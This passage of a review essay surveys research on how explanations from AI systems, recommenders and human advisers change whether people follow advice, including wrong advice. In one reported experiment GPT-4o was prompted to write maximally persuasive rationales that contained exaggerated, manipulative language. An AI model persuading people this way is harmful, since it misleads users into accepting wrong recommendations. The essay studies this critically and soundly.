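*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) started from a bare recommendation, with no explanation. Half of the 320 online participants judged incomes from the 1994 census, as Zhang and colleagues' workers had, but with the dollar amounts converted to today's money. The other half judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o predicted each outcome from a short list of facts about the person, such as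 age, study time and parents' education. It was right on roughly three quarters of the census cases and two thirds of the student cases.

One group of 80 saw only the prediction. Three other groups of 80 also saw a rationale from GPT-4o, with a different version for each group. The researchers asked the model to explain its prediction for the neutral version, and to explain it in a persuasive style for the mildly persuasive version. They tried to make the third version as persuasive as possible, and found exaggerated and manipulative language when they analyzed its wording. The three versions were similar in length and reading difficulty. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it. Each participant judged 20 cases and rated their confidence each time.

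Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive rationales to make people follow the AI more often and make less accurate decisions. They preregistered these main hypotheses, recording them before collecting data. Preregistration prevents researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting only the ones that worked. They also ran unplanned exploratory analyses, which are better at suggesting ideas than at confirming them.

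| Measure | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Preregistered | No measurable difference between groups (p = 0.44) |
| How often people followed the AI | Preregistered | Groups differed (p = 0.03) |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | Preregistered | No sign that rationales changed it |
| Following on right and wrong predictions separately | Exploratory | Rationales raised following on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones |
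| Time taken to decide | Exploratory | Longest with the most persuasive rationales (overall p = 0.03) |
| People more accurate than the AI | Exploratory | 30.0% with the prediction alone, 31.2% neutral, 22.5% mildly persuasive, 23.8% most persuasive; differences not significant |

In the preregistered analysis, only the neutral rationale made people significantly more likely to follow the AI's advice than the prediction alone did (p = 0.03). The mildly persuasive rationale came close to significance (p < 0.09), and the effect weakened with the most persuasive one, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The results therefore did not support the hypothesis that people follow advice more when the text is more persuasive.

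The exploratory split between right and wrong predictions suggests that much of the extra following happened when GPT-4o was wrong. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. This gap was smaller among people who saw rationales. Marusich and colleagues describe this as reduced discernment and think it may be why accuracy didn't improve. They give no statistical test for it. Each participant saw only about six wrong predictions, so each group's rate of following them rests on fewer than 500 decisions.

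Accuracy might have looked the same even if discernment hadn't changed. If people followed both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, and the AI was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would rise by only two points. An experiment with 80 people in each group and 20 cases each would probably miss a gain of that size. Their result on accuracy is therefore less conclusive than the one for beer reviews, which was measured more precisely.

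Newer models had come out by the time Marusich and colleagues finished collecting data. They ran the same prompts on some of them and got similar text and similar accuracy. They haven't run a new experiment, but they don't expect the results to be very different.

*When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, describes how Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues revised their claim of a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations made people more confident and more reliant on AI. In their experiment, people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw the AI's estimate of its chance of being right. In August 2026 the researchers posted a revision of their paper under a new title. The two percentages were the same, but the differences between the four kinds of help they had tested were not statistically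 significant (p = 0.055), and they now concluded that no kind of help works best everywhere. The difference may still be real, because the p-value is close to the usual threshold. One rate was more than twice the other and the result still missed significance, so the experiment probably contained too few mistakes to tell. The experiment also compared an explanation with a confidence score, so it doesn't show the effect of adding an explanation.

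### Screening ideas for a competition

The workers in the preceding experiments had little at stake and no special knowledge of the task. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied people screening real proposals for MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 submissions, or about 13 each. According to an earlier paper from the project, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners, and the AI was GPT-4. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation to pass or reject each submission, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

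Evaluators who had the AI's help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than evaluators who worked alone and never saw them. This figure combines both groups that had the AI, so it does not isolate the effect of rationales, though people sometimes read it that way. It is also unclear whether the increase is 19% or 19 percentage points, the wording in the abstract of Lane and Boussioux's working paper. Percentage points fit better with the figures in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the consultancy Okoone, which puts agreement at 54% for people working alone and roughly 75% for both groups with the AI. An increase of 19 points from 54% gives 73%, while a relative increase of 19% gives only 64%.

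If Okoone's second-hand figures are right, the rationales did little to increase how often people followed the AI overall, but they changed which advice people followed. In the latest version of the paper, Lane and colleagues report that evaluators with rationales followed recommendations to reject disproportionately often, and so turned down substantially more submissions that should have gone forward. TECHNIS (2026), a series of online seminars on innovation, published the abstract of this version for a talk in November.

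The latest version also changes the conclusion about quality. In 2025 Lane and colleagues found that both groups with the AI did better than people working alone. Now, judging decisions against the verdicts of independent experts, they find that bare recommendations improved decisions and that recommendations with rationales did not. The two groups with the AI may still not differ measurably from each other, so this result doesn't establish that the rationales cancelled the benefit of the AI, though some press coverage said they did. In both versions, rationales didn't make decisions any better than bare recommendations did.

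A proposal has no known right answer at the time of screening, unlike a review, which has a known label, or the students in the previous experiment, who had either passed or failed. "Wrong" advice here therefore means advice that went against the expert panel, which had four members according to Okoone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes evaluators passing up promising innovations. These are ideas that the panel thought promising, and some may fail anyway. The panel is a reasonable standard for an organisation that wants its screeners to agree with its experts, but it makes the error rate depend on four people's judgement.

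Okoone notes that evaluators who read rationales for rejection also let through fewer submissions that the experts would have turned down. So when the AI recommended rejection, these evaluators followed it more often whether or not it agreed with the experts, the same pattern as in the other two experiments. Whether this does harm depends on which kind of mistake matters more. A competition that wants to find unusual ideas loses more from a wrong rejection than from an extra proposal in the next round, while an organisation checking for fraud may prefer to be cautious.

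It is also unclear how far Lane and colleagues expected the result on rejections. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record planned trials, appears to describe this experiment. The planned sample was around 400 participants, but 228 took part. The listed outcomes include speed, consistency, confidence and overall decision quality, but not the difference between advice to reject and advice to accept, so it is safer to treat that difference as exploratory until another experiment replicates it.

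### Doctors and people without medical training

Most of the evidence on wrong advice comes from online workers doing short tasks, and Bansal and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to experts making serious decisions. According to the health technology news site DHInsights (2026), an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 had primary care doctors and people without medical training look at pictures of skin lesions with AI help. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation, such as text from a language model.

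VietNamNet's Vietnamese article *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh nhưng không thay thế* reports the results of what seems to be the same experiment. People without medical training became more accurate with every kind of AI help, mainly because they followed the AI, and they made more mistakes when it was wrong. Explanations from a language model had the strongest effect, and people who read them were also more confident in their wrong answers. The doctors were less affected by wrong advice and did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

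This suggests that expertise protects people from misleading explanations, plausibly because a doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind can notice when a rationale doesn't fit. But the two groups did different tasks, so the gap between them could come from the task as well as from their training. People without training only had to say whether a mole might be cancerous, while doctors had to list the possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. Lane and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having experts and community screeners judge the same submissions.

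### What the meta-analyses pooled

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many experiments on explanations into an average effect, which depends less on any one task or sample. People with an AI and explanations performed better than people working alone, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions had no effect. Marusich and colleagues consider their own result on accuracy consistent with this, and note that most earlier research was on explanations that list features or rules. They also cite an exception, an experiment on mushroom picking in which explanations improved people's decisions.

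*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured the accuracy or quality of work by people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks where people had to make a decision, and they tended to occur when the AI was more accurate than the person. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to the result.

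Both meta-analyses support the finding that explanations seldom make people more accurate than recommendations alone do. Neither can show whether explanations make people accept more wrong advice, because they pool overall performance. An average effect of zero could mean that explanations changed nothing, or that they led people to follow both correct and wrong advice more often and the effects on accuracy cancelled out.

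Pooling experiments can also hide the effect when it is the same in all of them. Suppose that in two experiments explanations make people follow advice ten points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy rises by eight points if the AI is right 90% of the time, as in the first experiment, and stays the same if it is right half the time, as in the second. A meta-analysis of the two would show an average gain of four points, although people in both experiments became ten points worse at rejecting wrong advice.

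To pool the effect of explanations on acceptance of wrong advice, researchers would need to know how often people in each experiment followed wrong recommendations with and without explanations, and how many wrong recommendations each rate is based on. Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues show separate results for right and wrong advice only in charts. Bansal and colleagues have released their data, however, so anyone can calculate the rates for the beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions.

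## Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people choose

Recommender systems suggest films, books, music or products by predicting what a person will like. Researchers were testing explanations for these suggestions by 2000, and they soon distinguished two effects. They call an explanation persuasive if it makes a person want an item, and effective if it helps the person judge how much they will like it. Bilgic and Mooney measured effectiveness in 2005, sixteen years before Bansal and colleagues published their experiment with Marvin.

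### Twenty-one ways to recommend a film

MovieLens is a website that recommends films by collaborative filtering. It predicts what a person will like from the opinions of users whose past ratings resemble that person's. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, tested 21 styles of explanation on 78 MovieLens users. The participants imagined that the site had recommended a film to them and, for each explanation, rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see it.

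The highest-scoring explanation, with an average of 5.25, was a simple bar chart showing how many similar users had rated the film good, neutral or bad. A statement of how often MovieLens had correctly predicted the person's past ratings scored 5.19. With no supporting information the average was about 4.5, so the best explanations added roughly three quarters of a point. Some styles scored lower than no explanation, such as the film's average rating among all users, which scored 3.94.

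Nobody in this experiment watched the film, so the scores measure only how persuasive the explanations were. A good film and a bad one with identical charts would have earned the same score. The charts also tend to look favourable because MovieLens users give more high ratings than low ones.

### Seven aims

In *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2007), Tintarev and Masthoff listed seven things an explanation might achieve. They briefly defined each one in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012).

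| Aim | What the explanation does |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Shows how the system works |
| Scrutability | Lets people tell the system that it is wrong |
| Trust | Makes people more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Helps people make good decisions |
| Persuasiveness | Convinces people to try or buy the item |
| Efficiency | Helps people decide faster |
| Satisfaction | Makes the system easier or more enjoyable to use |

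An explanation can achieve one aim and fail at another. If a site describes a film as a funny comedy, the description may help a person decide whether to watch it, but it does not reveal that the site picked the film because similar users liked it. Tintarev and Masthoff warn that persuasiveness may reduce effectiveness, and they ask researchers to state which aim they are testing and choose a measure that fits it.

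Tintarev and Masthoff found several studies that had not separated effectiveness from persuasiveness. One group of researchers measured effectiveness by counting how many recommendations people accepted. In general, Tintarev and Masthoff consider this a measure of persuasiveness, because people can accept things that they later regret. They made an exception for that study, in which the system suggested people to add to a social network. The participants already knew those people, so accepting a suggestion did show that it was a good one.

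Other researchers ask participants whether an explanation helped them judge an item. Tintarev and Masthoff think the answers may partly reflect how much people liked the explanation.

### Rating the item twice

Bilgic and Mooney's measure has three steps.

1. The person rates the item after seeing only the explanation.
2. The person tries the item.
3. The person rates it again.

The gap is the first rating minus the second:

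gap = rating from the explanation − rating after trying the item

The gap is positive if the person overrated the item and negative if they underrated it. An effective explanation keeps the gap small, because someone who already has a good idea of the item learns little from trying it. Persuasiveness depends only on the first rating.

Suppose two people with identical tastes rate the same four films from 1 to 7. One sees a bar chart of other people's ratings, and the other reads a short description of each film. The ratings below are invented.

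| Film | Rating after watching | First rating, bar chart | Gap | First rating, description | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 6 | +2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 5 | +3 | 3 | +1 |
| D | 3 | 5 | +2 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 3.75 | 5.5 | +1.75 | 3.5 | −0.25 |

The bar chart is more persuasive, since it produces first ratings two points higher on average, but it is also more misleading. If both people watch any film they expect to rate 5 or more, the one with the bar charts watches all four and likes only film A, while the one with the descriptions watches only film A.

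The average gap can hide large errors, because overrating one film cancels out underrating another. Imagine a third style of explanation that leads to first ratings of 3, 6, 4 and 2. The gaps are −3, +2, +2 and −1, which average zero, yet this person would skip film A, the best of the four, and watch film B. Researchers can avoid this problem by ignoring the signs, which makes the average gap 2 points for the third style, 1.75 for the bar chart and 0.75 for the description. Bilgic and Mooney kept the signs but also checked whether the first and second ratings rose and fell together, which they would not do for the third style.

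### Books that people overrated

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion*, applied the measure to a system that recommended books. They compared three styles of explanation: a chart of similar users' ratings, like the one that had done best on MovieLens; a list of keywords from the book that matched the reader's tastes; and a list of the books the reader had rated that most influenced the recommendation.

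People who saw the chart overrated the books. Gedikli and two colleagues wrote in a 2011 paper on tag-cloud explanations that such charts are good at promoting items but make it harder for people to judge their quality. Bilgic and Mooney had developed the keyword style to avoid this problem. The effectiveness result for the list of influential books was not significant.

So the style that made people keenest to see a film in one experiment misled people about books in another. The comparison isn't exact, since the experiments used different items and different people. Bilgic and Mooney's participants also read online reviews rather than the books themselves before giving their second rating, so that rating was still a prediction, though a better-informed one.

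### Films, cameras and what people liked to read

Tintarev and Masthoff made the most thorough use of the measure in four experiments, three on films and one on cameras, each with 33 to 48 people in the analysis. They picked items at random instead of using a recommender system because they also wanted to know how well explanations describe items a person would dislike, and real systems mostly show items a person is predicted to like.

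Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation. The baseline was a single fact that could apply to anyone, such as whether the film was on a list of top-rated films in the Internet Movie Database. The second described features of the item, such as its genre and director. The third described the features the participant had said they cared about most, and pointed out any of their favourite actors or directors. Tintarev and Masthoff expected this personalized kind to be the most effective.

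*The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008) describes the first experiment in full. In it, 46 people rated up to ten films each, before and after reading reviews on Amazon. Participants underrated films more often than they overrated them, whichever explanation they saw. Explanations with randomly chosen features led to the highest first ratings, 3.85 out of 7, compared with 3.45 for the baseline and 3.61 for personalized explanations. They also led to the smallest gaps between the two ratings, 1.14 points compared with 1.38 and 1.40, but the differences between the gaps could be due to chance.

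This shows that a persuasive explanation need not mislead people. These participants expected too little of the films, so an explanation that raised their expectations also brought them closer to their later opinions. The gain depends on the situation, as it does when people blindly follow an AI that is better than they are, and people may be no better at telling good from bad.

In Tintarev and Masthoff's last experiment, 48 people watched up to three short films each. This time, the personalized explanations often named actors and directors the participants had never heard of.

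| Explanation | First rating | Average gap | Average size of gap | No opinion before watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on a list of top-rated films | 4.28 | −0.41 | 1.09 | 28.9% |
| Features of the film | 4.45 | −0.08 | 1.78 | 7.0% |
| Features chosen for the viewer | 4.31 | −0.41 | 1.69 | 11.4% |

The three groups' first ratings did not differ significantly, so no kind of explanation was clearly more persuasive than another. The viewers in the second row overrated and underrated the films almost equally, so their errors cancelled out to an average gap close to zero, although a typical rating was off by 1.78 points.

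The baseline had the smallest typical error, and the difference was statistically significant. But viewers who saw it gave no first rating more than a quarter of the time, and Tintarev and Masthoff left those cases out of the calculation. Many of the remaining ratings were near the middle of the scale. Someone who knows nothing about a film and answers 4 can't be wrong by more than three points, so a cautious guess can look like a good judgement. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore advise researchers to report how many people declined to give a rating and to look at how the ratings spread across the scale.

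The explanations did help people form an opinion. When participants had seen only a film's title, 35.6% of the time they had no opinion on whether they would like it. After they read an explanation, this fell to 15.9%.

People also liked some explanations that did not help them choose well. In the camera experiment, with 47 people, personalized explanations got an average rating of 3.27 out of 7, compared with 2.38 for plain descriptions of features. But people who read the personalized ones changed their minds more when they learned about the camera, by 1.88 points compared with 1.14. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude from their first three experiments that personalization made people more satisfied but the explanations less effective, though the loss of effectiveness was not statistically significant in the film experiments. Workers likewise found the hand-picked highlights on the beer reviews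 useful, but did not become more accurate.

### Taste and correct answers

In experiments where advice is either right or wrong, a persuasive explanation makes people follow advice more often, including wrong advice. An effective explanation widens the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. A person who overrates a film and watches it makes the same kind of mistake as a worker who accepts a wrong label from Marvin. Skipping a film they would have loved is like rejecting a correct label.

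One of the two mistakes can be worse than the other, as in the screening competition. In an earlier study by Tintarev and Masthoff, people considered explanations that made them overrate an item less helpful than explanations that made them underrate it, especially for expensive purchases such as cameras and holidays.

Whether a borrower repays a loan doesn't depend on the loan officer's opinion, but a film recommendation can be judged only by the viewer's own later rating. A University of Michigan lecture on recommender systems describes a study by Cosley and colleagues in which people who rated a film twice gave consistent ratings about 60% of the time. A viewer's two ratings will therefore sometimes differ even if the explanation was perfect.

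The second rating can also shift towards what people have read. Cosley and colleagues showed users predictions of how they would rate films, some of them randomly raised or lowered. The users' own ratings moved in the same direction. If an explanation has a similar influence that lasts until after the film, it will raise both ratings and keep the gap between them small, so a persuasive explanation will look effective.

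This might not be a measurement error. If someone enjoys a film more because an explanation told them what to look for, the enjoyment is real and the explanation has arguably helped them. A medical diagnosis is different, because a doctor's belief that a mole is harmless doesn't make it so. Experiments with known answers can therefore show more clearly that an explanation has misled people.

The people who provide the explanations also want different things. An online shop earns money when a customer buys, so it has a reason to prefer persuasive explanations. But even a shop has reasons to be careful. Tintarev and Masthoff expect customers to lose trust in a system that leads them to buy things they don't like, especially when the purchase is as large as a house. They add that explanations that make people underrate items reduce a shop's sales. A hospital gains nothing when a doctor accepts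 a wrong diagnosis, but a company that sells diagnostic software might judge its product by how often doctors accept the suggestions, which would reward persuasive explanations just as sales do.

### Explanations written by language models

Older recommender systems explained their suggestions by filling in fixed sentences, such as "You often listen to this artist." Language models can write a different explanation for every user, and recent studies have looked at how persuasive these explanations are.

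Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026), in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, generated explanations for music and film recommendations from three systems. One relied on similar users, another on hidden patterns in people's ratings, and the third recommended the most popular items to everyone. Each recommendation came with five explanations. One used a fixed sentence, and a language model wrote the other four, each with different instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then scored all the explanations from 1 to 5.

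One set of instructions told the model to write like a critic in a newsletter of personal recommendations. These instructions raised the persuasiveness score by 0.30 points for music and 0.27 for films, compared with plainer instructions that contained the same facts about the user. The transparency score fell slightly.

The largest gains were for the system that recommended popular items. Its fixed sentences could mention only an item's popularity, and for music they scored 1.97 for persuasiveness. The critic's version scored 4.36, close to the scores for the systems that took the user's tastes into account. The recommendations were the same, but the language model had connected a popular song to things the user was known to like, so the choice looked personal.

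A language model, not people, gave these scores, and for the figures above it also wrote the explanations. GPT-4.1-mini scored persuasiveness and satisfaction almost identically. Oshchepkov and Tommasel report 30 pairs of average scores for the two, and no pair differs by more than 0.03 points. The study did not measure effectiveness. It scored accuracy, but this meant whether the explanation agreed with what was known about the user's tastes, and an explanation can do that while recommending a song the user will hate.

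Studies with real users have given mixed results on whether explanations persuade people. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) found that explanations tailored to the user's situation made people more inclined to watch the recommended films. In *From latent factors to language* (2025), explanations did not significantly change how much people said they would like a film, but they may have made people more willing to try it. The second study compares its findings with earlier work by Lu and colleagues, in which people's ratings hardly changed after they read an explanation unless another person had written it.

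Both studies also measured effectiveness, but they relied on participants' own impressions. In *From latent factors to language*, people rated how well each explanation helped them judge whether they would like the film. Explanations that combined several kinds of information were rated lower than those that used only the person's viewing history. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, participants gave high ratings for effectiveness even when they had seen no explanation. Interviews suggested that such ratings are hard to interpret partly because many people judged the film and the explanation together, although they had been asked only about the explanation.

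*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) also relies on ratings. Participants read eight explanations of film recommendations and scored them on six qualities, including persuasiveness and how well they felt they understood the recommendation. An explanation could score highly on both and still lead people to films they dislike. Marusich and colleagues could check the effect of their persuasive rationales against real incomes and course results. For films, researchers would have to let people watch the film and then ask for their opinion again, as Tintarev and Masthoff did.

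## Reasons in advice between people and from early expert systems

Psychologists have run experiments on advice between people since the 1980s. Their best-known finding is that people usually take too little of each other's advice, which seems to contradict the experiments on AI. One explanation is that people don't know the adviser's reasons, in which case advisers should have more influence when they explain their advice. By the 1990s, researchers were testing the same idea on computer programs, mostly to get people to accept more of the programs' advice.

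### The judge-adviser experiment

In the standard experiment, a "judge" makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, then showed them each question again with their own estimate and an adviser's. A computer picked the adviser's estimate at random from 50 that other students had given in an earlier study. Each question had a different adviser, identified only by a letter. The students did not learn the correct dates during the experiment, but they earned an extra shekel for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

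Researchers summarise each decision with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the judge moves:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

One question asked when the Suez Canal opened. In Yaniv's example, the judge's first estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. If the judge's final estimate is 1885, the weight of advice is

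|1885 − 1905| / |1830 − 1905| = 20 / 75 ≈ 0.27

A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who goes halfway scores 0.5. The formula divides by zero if the advice matches the judge's first estimate. The score also makes little sense if the final estimate isn't between the first estimate and the advice, but this happened in fewer than 5% of cases.

On average, Yaniv's students gave the advice a weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Other experiments typically find weights between 0.2 and 0.3. Researchers call this egocentric discounting.

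Discounting advice often makes people's estimates less accurate. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the judge who moves to 1885 is off by 16 years, while one who moves halfway is off by less than two. If two people are about equally good at a task, averaging their estimates usually reduces the error, because their mistakes partly cancel. Yaniv's students became more accurate by using the advice, but not as accurate as they could have been.

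*Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews this research, explains that a weight of 0.5 is the right target only if the adviser is exactly as reliable as the judge. A more reliable adviser deserves more weight. In one experiment by Schultze and two colleagues, the advice came from a random number generator and deserved no weight, but participants still gave it about as much as they gave advice from people who weren't labelled as experts.

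Like the agreement rate, weight of advice doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. If the adviser had dated the canal's opening to 1950, a judge who again gave the advice a weight of 0.27 would have moved from 1905 to 1917, away from the correct date.

### Why people discount advice

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Someone who dates an event to 1905 may remember a film or a history lesson that suggested that year, but gets only the number 1830 from the adviser. If people weight an opinion by the evidence they can recall for it, they will favour their own.

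Two findings fit this account. Yaniv's more knowledgeable students gave advice less weight, presumably because they had more evidence for their own answers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people who hadn't formed an opinion before seeing several advisers' estimates combined those estimates with little bias. Neither finding is decisive, because knowledgeable people have good reason to trust themselves more, and people without an opinion of their own have nothing to be biased towards, whatever causes the bias.

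In a simple version of the account, the weight of advice is the adviser's share of all the reasons a judge can think of. A judge with three reasons for their own estimate and one for the adviser's gives the advice a weight of 1/4. If the adviser supplies two more reasons, the weight should rise to 3/6, or a half. If the judge instead forgets two of their own reasons, the weight should also rise to a half.

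In this calculation, an adviser with three plausible reasons gets the same weight whether the advice is right or wrong. Reasons would help people tell good advice from bad only if the reasons for bad advice were noticeably worse. For the law school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, a researcher had deliberately made the reasons for good and bad advice equally well written.

The prediction about forgetting failed when researchers tested it. Soll and Mannes took away the information on which people had based their first estimates, and people discounted advice as much as before. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, describe that result and report a more direct test. In the first of their four experiments, 99 online participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each estimate again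 beside one from another participant and could revise their answer. On one question, the researchers secretly swapped the labels, so participants saw their own first estimate presented as someone else's and an arbitrary number presented as their own. Afterwards, 23% said they had noticed a change, and the researchers analysed the answers of the other 76.

In all four experiments, participants leaned towards the estimate they believed was their own, although the one they had reasons for was labelled as the other person's. If people favour their own opinion because they know the reasons for it, these participants should have leaned the other way. They might have made up reasons on the spot for the estimate they believed was theirs, but people under time pressure, who had less chance to do so, favoured it just as much.

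Trouche and colleagues think instead that people discount advice by default, because other people's interests may differ from their own. People make exceptions for advisers who seem competent and honest, and for those who offer strong arguments. On this view, reasons should still lead people to give advice more weight, because a good argument gives them grounds to drop their caution.

Several experiments that Trouche and colleagues cite found that people discount advice less when they can exchange arguments with the adviser. According to *Context of advice*, Liberman and colleagues had pairs of people discuss their estimates before each gave a final one, which reduced discounting but didn't eliminate it. The evidence therefore supports the prediction that supplying reasons reduces discounting more than it supports the theory behind that prediction.

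### Giving an explanation and receiving one

People in a discussion come up with reasons as well as hear them, and coming up with reasons for a claim can itself make them more confident in it. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments that found this effect when people had to explain why a claim might be true or imagine that it was. The claim doesn't have to be true, since people can become surer of either of two opposite outcomes if they are asked to explain it. Koehler suggests that people have to assume for a moment that a claim is true in order to explain it, and that this assumption then affects how they see the problem and what evidence they look for.

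Schultze and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight after thinking of reasons it might be correct, and less after thinking of reasons it might be wrong.

All this evidence is about people who produce explanations rather than read them, so Koehler's review only indirectly supports the idea that AI explanations persuade people. To follow an AI's argument, readers may also have to assume briefly that the AI is right, but these experiments didn't test that. The effect may well be weaker for readers. Yaniv opens his paper with Blaise Pascal's remark that people are more easily convinced by reasons they found themselves than by those of others.

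### Gut feeling and market research

Few researchers have varied the justification for a person's advice while keeping the advice the same. Tzioti, Wierenga and van Osselaer compared advice based on intuition with advice based on analysis in *The Effect of Intuitive Advice Justification on Advice Taking* (2014). Tzioti's 2010 dissertation, *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice*, describes an earlier version of the work in detail.

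In the first experiment, 76 students played a junior product manager whose company might launch an American brand of potato chips in Italy. They moved a slider between "definitely a no-go" and "definitely a go", read three pieces of advice from a colleague, all in favour of the launch, and moved the slider again. Each piece of advice began with a phrase such as "My gut tells me" for one group and "The market research data tell me" for another. A third group read the same advice without these openings.

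The second and third experiments, with 118 and 102 students, varied the adviser's rank. The second used the potato chips again. In the third, students chose which of two films, *Case 39* or *Shutter Island*, a company should market, a task that other students had rated as less structured.

| Task | Adviser | Intuition | No justification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potato chips, first experiment | Junior colleague | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
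| Potato chips, second experiment | Junior colleague | 0.00 | not tested | 0.30 |
| Potato chips, second experiment | Senior colleague | 0.25 | not tested | 0.33 |
| Choice of film | Junior colleague | 0.28 | not tested | 0.33 |
| Choice of film | Senior colleague | 0.50 | not tested | 0.31 |

The figures are average weights of advice. In the first experiment, mentioning analysis roughly doubled the weight compared with no justification, and mentioning a gut feeling reduced it almost to zero. In the second, when the adviser was a senior colleague, appealing to intuition worked about as well as appealing to analysis. For the choice of film, intuition worked better than analysis.

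Advisers who admit they are relying on instinct can apparently be less persuasive than advisers who give no justification. Tzioti contrasts this with an experiment in which people waiting to use a photocopier were more willing to let someone go first if that person gave any reason at all.

Only the first experiment had a group without a justification, so it is the only evidence here on when a justification raises or lowers the weight of advice. That evidence isn't strong. Tzioti reports p = 0.04 for both comparisons with unjustified advice, but this is from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.07 for each. The difference between analytic and intuitive justifications is much clearer. *Advisor gender and advice justification in advice taking* also found that online workers and Brazilian professionals generally valued analytic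 justifications more than intuitive ones.

The analytic justification also gave the students little information, since they read that market research supported the launch but saw no figures from it. The argument, for example that Italians are keen on American products, was the same in all three groups, so the extra weight can't have come from a better view of the adviser's reasons, which Yaniv and Kleinberger's account would require. More likely, the students took the mention of data as a sign that the adviser had done some work. Seniority seems to have reassured them in a similar way when the adviser offered only a gut feeling.

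### Expert systems and reluctant users

Expert systems were programs that applied rules collected from specialists to problems such as diagnosing an infection. MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, could explain its advice, partly because its developers expected doctors to reject a program that couldn't. Many users ignored good advice from computers. *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) describes an experiment in which students kept overriding a forecasting program even though they could see that it was beating them and that overriding it was losing them money.

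In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called underreliance "disuse" and overreliance "misuse" (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). Researchers who studied explanations in this period were mostly trying to reduce disuse, so they treated greater acceptance as a success.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. They tested three types of explanation. Suppose that such a system concludes that a company has set aside too little money for unpaid bills:

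- A trace lists the rules and steps that led to the conclusion.
- A justification gives the underlying reason, for example that customers are paying later than they used to and so more of them will probably never pay.
- A strategy explanation describes the system's overall plan, such as checking the largest accounts first.

Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications changed their beliefs the most. Justifications also come closest to the reasons a human adviser would give. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation, likewise found that people's opinions of a system depended heavily on whether it offered justifications. Justifications even affected their ratings of how easy the system was to use.

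Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and can't easily be checked. Persuasion is also most dangerous in those fields, because users have little chance of finding out that they accepted a mistake. The experiment had only 20 auditors, so it gives at best a rough idea of the size of the effect.

Later experiments tested forecasting programs instead of expert systems. Lawrence and colleagues found that people accepted more of a program's advice, and were more confident, when it explained either the forecasting method or what the forecast meant. Gönül and colleagues gave 116 business students 30 graphs, each with a forecast of the next value, a range that should contain that value 95% of the time, and an explanation. Students kept closer to the program's ranges when the explanation was long, and also when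 it sounded confident.

Length and tone are poor guides to whether a forecast is right. According to research cited in *Trust is a two way street*, people also take confident human advisers to be more accurate, even though confidence and accuracy are only weakly related. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, however, the most persuasive rationales led to a smaller increase in people following the advice than the neutral ones did.

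### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

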